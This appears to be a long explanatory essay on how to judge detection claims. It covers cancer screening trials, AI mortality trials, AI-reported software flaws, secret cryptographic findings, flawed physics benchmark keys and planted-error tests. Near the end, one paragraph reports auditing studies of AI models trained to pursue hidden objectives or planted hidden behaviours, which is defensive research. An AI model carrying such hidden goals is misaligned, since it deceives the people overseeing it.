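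Sasieni and colleagues say that their data cannot yet separate earlier detection from overdiagnosis, but they consider overdiagnosis unlikely. They point out that aggressive cancers release more DNA, and that patients with positive results in earlier studies survived about as long as other patients with cancer. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because doctors had already diagnosed the patients in those studies. Their survival is weak evidence about people whose cancers only the blood test would have found.

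Publicity can obscure the surplus. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) says that the test found roughly four to seven times as many cancers as standard care alone, most of them at earlier stages. In NHS-Galleri, the number found *by screening* was four times as high, but the total number of people diagnosed rose by only 7%. Only 39% of the cancers that Galleri found were at stage I or II. Those found at earlier stages are a majority only if stage III is included, and the trial defined stage III as late.

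### Two readings of the same result

GRAIL and the trial's investigators emphasise the stage IV results. They think the first test uncovered a backlog of cancers that had already reached stage III without causing symptoms, and that the benefit began to show once this backlog had cleared. The rate ratio for stage IV cancer fell from 0.91 in the first round to 0.78 in the second and 0.74 in the third. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer*, Charles Swanton, one of the chief investigators, calls the reduction "clinically meaningful" because the outlook is much worse at stage IV than at earlier stages. According to the same announcement, mortality data are needed to confirm a benefit.

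The tested group had 225 emergency diagnoses and the control group had 286. The difference supports this reading, because overdiagnosis cannot produce it.

The improvement from round to round could occur even if testing caught no cancer at an earlier stage. Suppose 20 people in each group have a stage III cancer without symptoms. Galleri finds all 20 in the tested group in the first year, while doctors find the 20 in the control group in the second year, still at stage III. The tested group then has 20 more late-stage cancers than the control group in the first year and 20 fewer in the second. The trial showed a similar pattern, with ratios of late-stage cancer in the tested group to the control group of 1.19, 0.95 and 0.88 in successive rounds. Only the total over all the years can show a real reduction, and so far it does not.

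Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist quoted by the Science Media Centre, objects to emphasising favourable secondary results when the main outcome failed. He calls such results "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit", and warns that more early-stage diagnoses can reflect overdiagnosis. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that the editorial published with the trial gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for screening whole populations. Others were more positive about the trial itself, including Nitzan Rosenfeld, who praises its scientific and statistical standards in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*.

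On 23 September 2026, the day after the results appeared, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted on the test. All ten voting members judged it safe and six judged it effective. Seven thought its benefits outweighed its risks, two voted against and one abstained. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel objected to the term "early detection" because the test had not been shown to be effective for that. Victor van Berkel, who voted in favour, said his yes was perhaps "a hopeful rather than an accurate one". The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice, and its decision was due within a few months of the vote.

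### What the deaths could settle

According to NHS-Galleri's *What happens next?*, the researchers are collecting another 12 months of data and plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last participant's final visit. Further follow-up should also help show whether there was overdiagnosis. Testing has ended in both groups, so the surplus of 237 cancers should shrink towards zero if they were merely found early. This is a clearer test than MASAI will have if both of its groups move on to AI screening.

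A clear fall in cancer deaths would answer the critics. Little or no difference would be harder to interpret, because Sasieni and colleagues did not design the trial to be large enough to compare cancer deaths. If 2,000 people in the control group die of cancer and Galleri prevents 100 such deaths in the screened group, the trial would have only about a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant result.

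Testing the control group's stored blood could improve those odds, because researchers could then compare deaths only among the people whom Galleri flagged or would have flagged. People with a negative result can gain nothing from early treatment, so their deaths only add noise. If 500 of the 2,000 deaths were among people with positive samples, researchers would be comparing 500 deaths with 400, and the chance of a significant result would rise to about nine in ten. Researchers would also learn what happens to people with a positive result when nobody acts on it, evidence that most studies of detection lack.

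### CT screening for lung cancer

Screening with low-dose CT reduced deaths from lung cancer, which screening with chest X-rays had failed to do. The American National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 to three yearly low-dose CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. In the results published in 2011, the death rate from lung cancer was 20% lower in the CT group than in the X-ray group (95% confidence interval 7% to 27%).

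| | CT | Chest X-ray | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 593 | 363 | +63% |
| Stage III | 221 | 231 | −4% |
| Stage IV | 226 | 335 | −33% |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 356 | 443 | −20% |

Stage III and IV cancers together fell by 21%, almost exactly as much as deaths. As in UKCTOCS, stage III cancers hardly changed, but stage IV cancers fell a lot, and this mattered much more because stage IV was the most common stage among the people who had X-rays. In PLCO, X-rays were no better than ordinary care, so comparing CT with X-rays probably did not exaggerate the benefit of CT.

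At first the CT group had 119 more lung cancers than the X-ray group. After a median of 11 years the difference was only 20 (1,701 against 1,681), which suggests that CT had mostly brought diagnoses forward. The X-ray group may also have had some overdiagnosis, which this comparison would not show. About 24% of CT scans were positive, and more than 96% of those were false alarms.

CT screening for lung cancer is the best precedent for hoping that a more sensitive AI will save lives. Screening with chest X-rays had not reduced deaths, but CT found smaller tumours of the same disease, and fewer people died. The benefit also depended on who was screened, since many of the tumours that CT found in never-smokers in the Japanese programme were probably harmless.

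### Whether stage can stand in for deaths

The trials can now be compared directly:

| Trial | Stage I or II | Stage III or IV | Stage IV | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKCTOCS, blood test | +39% | −10% | −24.5% | −4%, within chance |
| NLST, CT | +63% | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| NHS-Galleri, 12 cancer types | +16% | +3% | −14% | Not yet known |

A rise in early-stage cancer is a poor guide to whether screening reduces deaths, since it occurred in all three trials. A fall in late-stage cancer is a better guide. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast screening trials in which deaths fell by 28% on average where late-stage disease fell by 20% or more, but did not fall where it fell by less than 10%. Given that pattern, the UKCTOCS result is unsurprising and the NHS-Galleri result is discouraging.

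The relationship differs between cancers, however. Feng and colleagues pooled 41 screening trials in 2024 and found that falls in late-stage cancer were closely associated with falls in deaths for lung cancer, but not for bowel or prostate cancer. The total number of late-stage diagnoses for a multi-cancer test combines cancers for which stage matters a great deal with others for which it matters little, and includes many cancers that nobody has ever screened for in a trial. One of the researchers told The Cancer Letter, in *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, that for these reasons it is difficult to predict deaths from late-stage diagnoses. GRAIL replied that the analysis concerned tests for single cancers, and stood by its choice of endpoint. Its description of the analysis is fair, but the company is still without evidence that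 the link holds for its own test.

An independent simulation, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, estimated what a trial like NHS-Galleri might find if the test could detect cancers one to two years before their usual diagnosis. In the simulation, late-stage cancer fell by 6% to 23% over three years and cancer deaths fell by 6% to 9% over five, so even a large reduction in late-stage cancer came with a modest fall in deaths. The observed ratio of 1.03 is outside the simulated range, although its confidence interval includes a fall of up to 8%.

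Sasieni and colleagues defend late-stage cancer as an outcome that matters to patients and is available sooner than deaths. They also suggest that combining stages III and IV may hide useful shifts from stage IV to stage III. This is possible, and some cancers are still curable at stage III. But the NHS-Galleri researchers chose the combined measure before they saw the data, and UKCTOCS, where stage IV fell by more than it has in NHS-Galleri, is a warning against preferring stage IV afterwards.

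### AI trials that counted deaths

No trial of AI in cancer screening has yet reported its effect on deaths. The best evidence that an AI detector can save lives comes from hospital patients, for whom the outcome is known within weeks. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in Taiwan published a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Their AI used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. In one group, the doctors received the AI's report and a warning when it classified a patient as high-risk. In the other group, they gave usual care.

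Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients in the AI group, or roughly 55 fewer in total if the groups were about equal in size. The hazard ratio, which compares the two death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

Lead time and overdiagnosis cannot explain this result, because the researchers counted deaths among all patients. As expected, the benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs. Their hazard ratio was 0.69, and those in the AI group received more intensive care.

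Still, the upper end of the main confidence interval is very close to 1, so a few more deaths in the AI group would have made the result statistically non-significant. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients, a secondary outcome, fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Few treatments in medicine achieve a reduction of more than 90%, and this result rests on a small number of deaths, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

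The trial also does not show that the AI detected anything doctors could not, because no one asked the doctors in the control group which patients they thought were in danger. The warnings may have helped mainly by making busy doctors look again at patients whose risk they would have recognised. Simple alerts can do this too. In the SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia and published in 2024, an electronic alert for possible sepsis used a three-item score without machine learning. In-hospital deaths within 90 days fell by 15%. To find out what the ECG model adds, researchers could compare its warnings with equally frequent warnings from a simple score.

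An earlier trial of machine learning for sepsis had a more striking result. David Shimabukuro and colleagues reported in 2017 that 6 of 67 intensive care patients died when staff received the program's alerts, compared with 16 of 75 when staff relied on the hospital's existing alerts. The trial was so small that three more deaths in the first group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The ECG trial is much stronger evidence, but it needs repeating in other hospitals.

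### Deaths from the disease or from any cause

Lin and colleagues counted deaths from any cause, while most cancer screening trials count only deaths from the cancer they screen for. Critics of screening, including Vinay Prasad, argue that a test "saves lives" only if fewer people die overall, because deaths caused by treatment can offset the cancer deaths it prevents.

Assigning causes of death can also introduce bias. When a man with a screen-detected cancer dies of an unclear illness, his doctor may blame the cancer because it is in his notes, which makes screening look worse. Screening looks better than it should if a man dies of a heart attack after surgery for a harmless tumour and the certificate names only his heart. UKCTOCS reduced this risk by having a committee assign causes of death without knowing which group each woman was in. However, a death that the committee correctly attributes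 to surgery will still not count as a cancer death.

William Black and colleagues examined 12 cancer screening trials in 2002. In five of them, the screened group had fewer deaths from the target cancer but more deaths from all causes, or the reverse. This could mean that screening had caused other deaths, but chance would often produce the same pattern, because deaths from other causes are far more common.

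The main argument for counting only deaths from the target disease is that the trial can be smaller. Suppose that within ten years 10% of participants die from any cause and 0.3% die from the target cancer, and that screening prevents a fifth of those cancer deaths. Deaths from all causes then fall only from 10% to 9.94%.

| Outcome | Without screening | With screening | People needed in each group |
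|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the target cancer | 0.30% | 0.24% | About 118,000 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10.00% | 9.94% | About 3.9 million |

The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. No one is likely to run a trial with almost eight million people for each new detector, so requiring a fall in deaths from all causes would usually prevent even a good screening test from being approved.

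NLST is an exception, because lung cancer caused about a quarter of all deaths in its heavy smokers. Deaths from any cause were 6.7% lower with CT. Lung cancer deaths accounted for about 60% of that difference, and the rest could have been chance. In NELSON, a smaller Dutch and Belgian trial of CT screening, 24% fewer men died of lung cancer, but the ratio for deaths from any cause was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.11). This ratio is consistent with the benefit, because preventing a quarter of lung cancer deaths would have lowered total deaths by only about 6%, which is within the interval.

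Deaths from all causes are most useful as a check for harm. If the screened group has 50 fewer deaths from the target cancer but 200 more from other causes, researchers should look for deaths linked to biopsies, surgery and drugs before they recommend the test. If there is no clear difference in other deaths, the fall in cancer deaths is reasonable evidence of benefit, provided the researchers counted deaths from investigation and treatment as harms of screening.

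## Software flaws, wrong answer keys and planted errors

Trials that count cancer deaths take years because nobody can demonstrate that a particular tumour would have killed. A software flaw is easier to demonstrate. If an AI reports that a program fails on a certain input, anyone can run the program with that input to check. If the failure appears every time and stops once the developers correct the suspect code, the flaw exists, whatever experts previously thought of the code.

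This answers the first two of the four questions, whether there is a signal and whether it is a signal of the target condition, but it does not show that the detection was superhuman. Developers who see the failure can usually find the mistake in their code, so they had overlooked something that people can perceive, perhaps because nobody had looked carefully. A fair test would give human specialists the same code and a comparable amount of time.

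### How many reported flaws hold up

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The counts below come from Anthropic's May 2026 update and the project's dashboard, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

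| Findings in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those 1,752, valid flaws | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those 1,752, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Flaws of any rating reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Flaws fixed in the projects' own code | 97 |

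Six independent security firms did most of the checking. The positive predictive value of 90.6% is far higher than in cancer screening, but it applies only to flaws that the model had rated as serious, not to the other 16,817 candidates. The model also overrated 493 of the 1,587 valid flaws, which turned out to be less than high severity.

Anthropic projects that the existing candidates will yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The projection assumes the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, it is too high.

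None of these figures measures sensitivity, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Researchers could estimate that number by counting serious flaws that others later report in code the model had already examined, just as screening programs count interval cancers.

The security company VulnCheck checked the project's public ledger five months after it began. It found 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, and a larger number of reports marked as withdrawn or duplicate. VulnCheck therefore questioned Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were valid, which by then was 91.4%.

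The ledger is a reason for caution but does not refute the claim. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first, so it is evidence that the model is accurate, but it weakens the claim that the model found something everyone had missed. Rejections also tend to arrive sooner than fixes. Suppose an AI reports 1,000 flaws, 900 of them real. If maintainers reject the 100 false reports within a month but fix only 60 of the real flaws in that time, the ledger will list more rejections than fixes, although 90% of the reports were valid.

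One maintainer's experience is harder to reconcile with the claim. VulnCheck cites Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a confirmed vulnerability. If 90.6% of findings in curl were valid, the chance of a result this poor would be less than 1%, even counting the bug as valid.

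VulnCheck may have chosen curl because the result was bad. But developers have examined curl closely for many years, so it probably has few flaws left, which lowers the positive predictive value. Maintainers may also apply a stricter standard than outside firms. They know how people use their program, and may reject a failure that occurs in a test but could never occur in practice.

Fixes are a more demanding measure than confirmations, because maintainers have to decide that a flaw is worth their time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them, according to the dashboard. The low rate could mean that the flaws were unimportant, but volunteers with limited time would also fall behind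 if every report were serious.

Mozilla, which has a paid security team, fixed far more. The team found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. This is good evidence that the new model found flaws that earlier checks had missed. But part of the increase probably came from a backlog that had built up over years, as in the first round of a cancer screening programme. Later versions should therefore yield fewer.

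### Where the comparison with overdiagnosis breaks down

A reproducible failure does not show that anyone would have exploited the flaw. Jay Jacobs and colleagues estimated in 2020 that attackers had exploited only about one in twenty of the vulnerabilities published over the previous decade. Many of the others resemble overdiagnosed cancers, in that they were real and specialists may have rated them as serious, but developers would have replaced the software before anyone exploited them. A severity rating, like a tumour's grade, describes potential harm and cannot show whether that harm would have occurred.

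Unlike a tumour, a software flaw becomes more dangerous when more people can find it, because attackers search for flaws. If attackers have a 2% chance of discovering a particular flaw each year, they have about a 10% chance over five years. If better AI raises the yearly chance to 20%, the five-year chance rises to 67%. The estimate by Jacobs and colleagues dates from when finding flaws took much more skilled labour, so it probably understates the risk today. When a defender's AI finds an obscure flaw, that is evidence that attackers with a similar AI could find it too.

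Treatment also differs, because an operation helps at most one patient, while a software fix protects everyone who installs it. Developers can test the fix first and withdraw it if it causes trouble. But publishing a fix, unlike diagnosing a patient's cancer, can endanger other people, because it can reveal the flaw to attackers while many users still have the old version. Anthropic has cautioned, according to eWeek, that a fix in a project's code may not have reached most users.

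Fixing flaws can also do damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two American government agencies. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The report adds that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that this rush can cause new faults. The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The report gives a reason to count the harm from patches, but doesn't estimate how much of it is due to AI.

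The balance depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have used. Suppose developers fix 1,000 flaws, each fix has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and an outage costs as much as an attack:

| Share of flaws that attackers would have used | Attacks prevented | Outages caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the AI's reports are all correct, but fixing the flaws still does more harm than good. Developers can improve this balance by first fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use and by testing each fix for longer. Deciding whether to fix a flaw is like choosing between surgery and watchful waiting, except that an unfixed flaw can become dangerous as soon as an attacker finds it.

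### Confirming a finding that stays secret

A flaw is easy to check only if the discoverer shows the evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government but did not publish their methods, name any algorithm, or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

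Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed the finding. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned algorithms currently in use, but would not name them. He also said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

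A specialist agency's use of the word "valid" is strong evidence that the weakness exists. Such agencies employ expert codebreakers, and a false alarm would embarrass them and cost organisations a great deal of money. The companies also acted on the finding and moved up the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027.

The number of independent checks is less clear. Whitehouse said the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He did not say whether British experts had repeated the mathematics or assessed an American report. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one false claim in ten. Two reviewers who work separately would both accept only one in a hundred, but if the second relies on the first, the figure stays at one in ten. The two companies' separate discoveries would be a valuable replication if both companies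 had found the same weakness, but they did not say in their statement that they had.

Novelty is harder to establish than validity. An intelligence agency may know of results that academic cryptographers don't, so its view on whether a result is new is useful evidence. But an agency that had already discovered a weakness would have a reason to keep it secret. Even a new result would not show that the AI did something experts could not, because outsiders do not know how much the companies' researchers contributed or how hard anyone had looked before.

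Confirming that a weakness is real also doesn't establish how much it matters in practice. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a system in use. An attack might be a million times faster than the best earlier one and still take longer than anyone could wait. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the American agencies said the discoveries affected some systems "currently in use" but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". That description could fit a wide range of weaknesses.

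Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. A new group of researchers who plan to assess advances in code-breaking, described by Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, may be suitable. If several of them examined the evidence separately and published how severe they thought the discovery was, outsiders would learn much more than they can from the word "valid", even if the method stayed secret.

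Checking is much easier when it can be done openly, as with Anthropic's earlier results. In July 2026 Anthropic described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a shortened version of the AES cipher. When an attack on a weakened version of a scheme runs in a few hours, other researchers can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. If an attack is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run, a computer can instead verify a formal proof that it works as fast as claimed, but a person still has to check that the theorem matches the claim.

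Cryptographers also have a way to prove some claims without revealing the method. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the discoverer answers a series of mathematical challenges that someone without the solution would almost certainly fail. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes how Google used one in March 2026 to support its claim that it had a design for breaking a common kind of encryption on a future quantum computer. The design needed 1,175 logical qubits, the computer's basic units of information. Experts had thought at least 20 times as many were needed.

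The first version of Google's proof system could also certify false claims. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security firm exploited mistakes in Google's software to forge a proof of an apparently better result. The forged proof certified a design that lacked a type of logical operation any working design would need. Google corrected the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But until the correction, a passed check was weak evidence for those claims, because a proof could be forged.

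Google's result did not stay secret either. PostQuantum reports that an outside researcher, Schrottenloher, publicly reconstructed it. It also describes researcher Craig Gidney's argument that announcing a hidden solution helps others find it, because they then know the problem can be solved. For outsiders, a reconstruction is the best confirmation because it does not depend on the original discoverer's word or software.

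### When the answer key is wrong

Experts who disagree with an AI about a physics calculation can settle the matter by working it out again, an option radiologists often lack. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. One requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, then solving the new equations numerically. The researchers turned every answer into numbers that would be hard to guess and compared each AI's numbers with the expert's.

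OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, correctly answered 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they reviewed them with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems matched the corrected solutions.

The corrected calculation settled the matter. An expert who finds a wrong sign or a missing factor in her own work can point to the line, and any other physicist can check it. Her change of mind therefore deserves more trust than a radiologist's after a second look at a doubtful shadow, prompted by the AI's reading. The experts could see the errors once they looked, so these too were mistakes that people had overlooked.

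However, the researchers describe rechecking only the solutions that Astra's answers contradicted, a practice the FDA warns against for medical tests. The danger is smaller here because two people who make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same long number. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the same error could appear unnoticed in both the key and Astra's answer if a similar model had made it. Experts could test for this by reworking a random sample of the problems on which Astra and the key agreed from the start.

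Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, matched the final key on 46 problems, so it probably reached the corrected answer on most of the disputed ones too. This somewhat supports the corrections, although models from different companies may have learned the same errors from the same papers.

Disagreement with a key is most informative when the solver is very accurate. Write k for the share of answers in the key that are wrong and a for the share of problems that the AI gets wrong. If their mistakes are independent and never produce the same number,

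share of disagreements in which the key is wrong = k ÷ [k + a × (1 − k)]

If 8% of the original answers were wrong and an AI erred on 2% of problems, the answer key would be wrong in 81% of their disagreements, so every disagreement would be worth an expert's review. GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five models with web access, got 29 of the 50 problems wrong. At that 58% error rate, the same key would be wrong in only 13% of disagreements. This percentage is analogous to positive predictive value, with errors in the key as the target condition.

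A flawed key also hides differences among the best models. If 8% of its answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 92%. The problem affects more than one collection. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and they found that models were close to the maximum score.

### Planted errors

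Researchers can avoid a doubtful answer key by inserting the faults themselves. They then know how many there are and where, so they can measure sensitivity directly.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used this method with CriticGPT, a model they trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while paid human reviewers caught about 25%. It also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

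Later studies have planted faults in larger programs, in scientific papers and in AI models. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems together found 54 flaws planted in open-source software, about four in five of those planted. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Scoring only against the list of planted flaws would have counted those 18 as false alarms. Planting faults makes it possible to count the ones a system misses, but people still have to check the flags that are not on the list.

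Experts often miss planted errors too. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for a medical journal found only about three of the nine major errors planted in each paper. *FLAWS*, a 2025 study, used AI to insert 713 errors that undermined the claims of scientific papers. The best model tested, GPT-5, located 39% of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

For comparison, Guijin Son and colleagues collected 91 natural errors from 83 papers published in the same year, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of them, and only 6% of its flags matched a known error. The 6% may be too low, because some of the other flags could have been real errors that nobody had reported. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so the gap between 39% and 21% does not measure how much easier planted errors are to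 find. Newer models would also do better on both tests.

Stronger evidence comes from software testing. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt and colleagues ran eight automatic testing programs on software containing both planted and natural flaws. The programs found many of the planted flaws but none of the 50 natural ones. These were older tools, not AI models, but the result shows that a tool can do well on planted flaws and still miss all the natural ones.

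One reason is that reviewers have already removed most of the easy natural errors. Suppose authors make 100 obvious and 100 subtle errors, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones before publication. Suppose also that an AI finds 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that the AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, in equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 62.5% |
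| Natural, remaining after review | 10 | 80 | 37% |

The same AI does much worse on the errors that remain, which are the ones a superhuman detection claim is about.

An inserted error can also leave traces. Someone who changes a number in a paper's results may forget to change it in the summary, and the AI can then find the contradiction without understanding the science. Such a trace is a shortcut, like a hospital's marker on an X-ray. To test whether an AI relies on these traces, researchers could make harmless edits of the same kind and length in other papers. If the AI flags the harmless edits as often as the harmful ones, it is detecting the editing rather than the errors.

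In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained an AI model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. *AuditBench*, a 2026 study, used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Behaviours planted by training a model on invented documents were easier to uncover than those planted by training it on examples of the behaviour itself. A single detection rate for hidden behaviours would therefore depend partly on how they were planted.

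Most planted errors are also limited as a test of superhuman detection because a person or an existing AI had to think of them. Researchers can partly avoid this by planting faults that they can identify only from their own records. For example, they could alter a few measurements in a large dataset, keep the originals, and ask experts and an AI which values had changed. If the experts did no better than guessing and the AI did much better, the researchers could use the originals to prove the AI right.

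## Which evidence is required, and when accuracy is enough

Researchers who alter a dataset can use their own records to prove that an AI found the changes. A health service that wants to use a detector on healthy people needs evidence of more than accuracy, and how much more depends on who sets the requirements.

### The standards in force

Wilson and Jungner's 1968 report for the World Health Organization set out ten principles for screening. These included an important disease with a recognisable early stage, a well-understood natural history, an accepted treatment and a suitable test. None of the ten requires a trial showing that screening helps. The urine test for neuroblastoma would have met most of them, failing mainly on natural history, because doctors did not yet understand how often the tumours disappear.

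Patient.info's *Screening programmes in the UK* traces the current British criteria to these principles. The current criteria are stricter and come from the UK National Screening Committee, the expert group that advises the four UK governments on screening. The committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* lists 20 requirements, including evidence from high-quality randomised trials that the programme reduces mortality or morbidity (illness). Others are that treatment before symptoms leads to better outcomes than usual care, and that the benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis. Under the last criterion on the list, planners should expect public pressure for more sensitive tests and have a scientific justification for whatever they decide.

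The thresholds are slightly different for groups at high risk, because a trial may be impossible or unethical. But the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* keeps randomised trials as the expected standard wherever they are feasible. Using REDMOD only on people at raised risk, as Goenka proposes, would therefore probably not remove the need for a trial.

Most AI detectors would be added to an existing screening programme. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence generation when your digital technology is relevant to a national screening*, the committee reviews any "major change", such as replacing the main test or adding another, but not software that only improves administration. Besides accuracy, it considers unnecessary referrals, overdiagnosis, workload and whether the test works equally well in different groups. This guide for developers does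 not require a new mortality trial for every change, so the committee has some room for judgement.

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a detection aid, not whether the country should screen. Most companies use the 510(k) procedure, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends having clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. If they do so in separate sessions, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that the clinicians forget the images. The main measure is usually based on the ROC curve, with sensitivity and specificity reported alongside it.

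The guidance allows studies to use enriched collections of stored cases, and to use clinicians' opinions as the reference standard if those clinicians are not also readers in the study. It mentions randomised trials as an option, but these would also measure how accurately clinicians read. A company can therefore meet the recommendations without any evidence about stage at diagnosis or deaths.

These rules suit software that points out visible tumours but are poorly suited to claims of superhuman detection, because clinicians' opinions cannot confirm a finding that clinicians cannot see. If the AI flagged such a finding, readers could improve their scores only by trusting the AI.

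Three reporting guidelines apply to AI studies in general. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that a report on an accuracy study should contain. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies in clinics and has 17 items specific to AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, whose reports should state which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how staff used its output and what errors it made.

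| Standard | What it requires or recommends | Does it ask for patient outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Jungner | A suitable disease, test and treatment | Not from a trial of screening |
| UK National Screening Committee | Randomised trials, and more benefit than harm | Yes, for a new programme |
| FDA guidance on detection aids | Clinicians read more accurately with the software | No |
| STARD-AI | A full report of an accuracy study | No |
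| DECIDE-AI | A full report of early clinical use | No |
| CONSORT-AI | A full report of a randomised trial | Only those that the researchers chose to measure |

A team could follow CONSORT-AI perfectly in a trial that counted only polyps. Good reporting makes missing evidence easier to notice but does not supply it.

### When accuracy is enough

Requiring a mortality trial for every new test would be wasteful, because accuracy is sometimes enough. *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?* (Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes, 2006) sets out when, starting from the fact that a test helps patients mainly through the treatment it leads to. Earlier trials may already have shown that treatment works in the cases the old test finds. If a new test finds the same cases and is safer or raises fewer false alarms,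 patients should benefit at least as much as before, so the trials don't need to be repeated.

A more sensitive test also finds additional cases. The earlier trials did not include such patients, because the old test would have missed them. Treatment may help them more than it helped the trial patients, less, or not at all. Lord, Irwig and Simes conclude that doctors then need randomised trials in the newly detected cases, but that accuracy is still enough if the new cases are the same type of disease as the old ones, or if treatment is known to work equally well across all types.

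For example, suppose an old test finds 100 cancers and treating them prevents 20 deaths. Four new tests might compare with it as follows:

| What the new test finds | Cancers found | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100, with half the false alarms | 100 | 20 |
| The same 100 and 30 similar ones | 130 | 26 |
| The same 100 and 30 harmless ones | 130 | 20 |
| 70 of the same cancers and 30 harmless ones | 100 | 14 |

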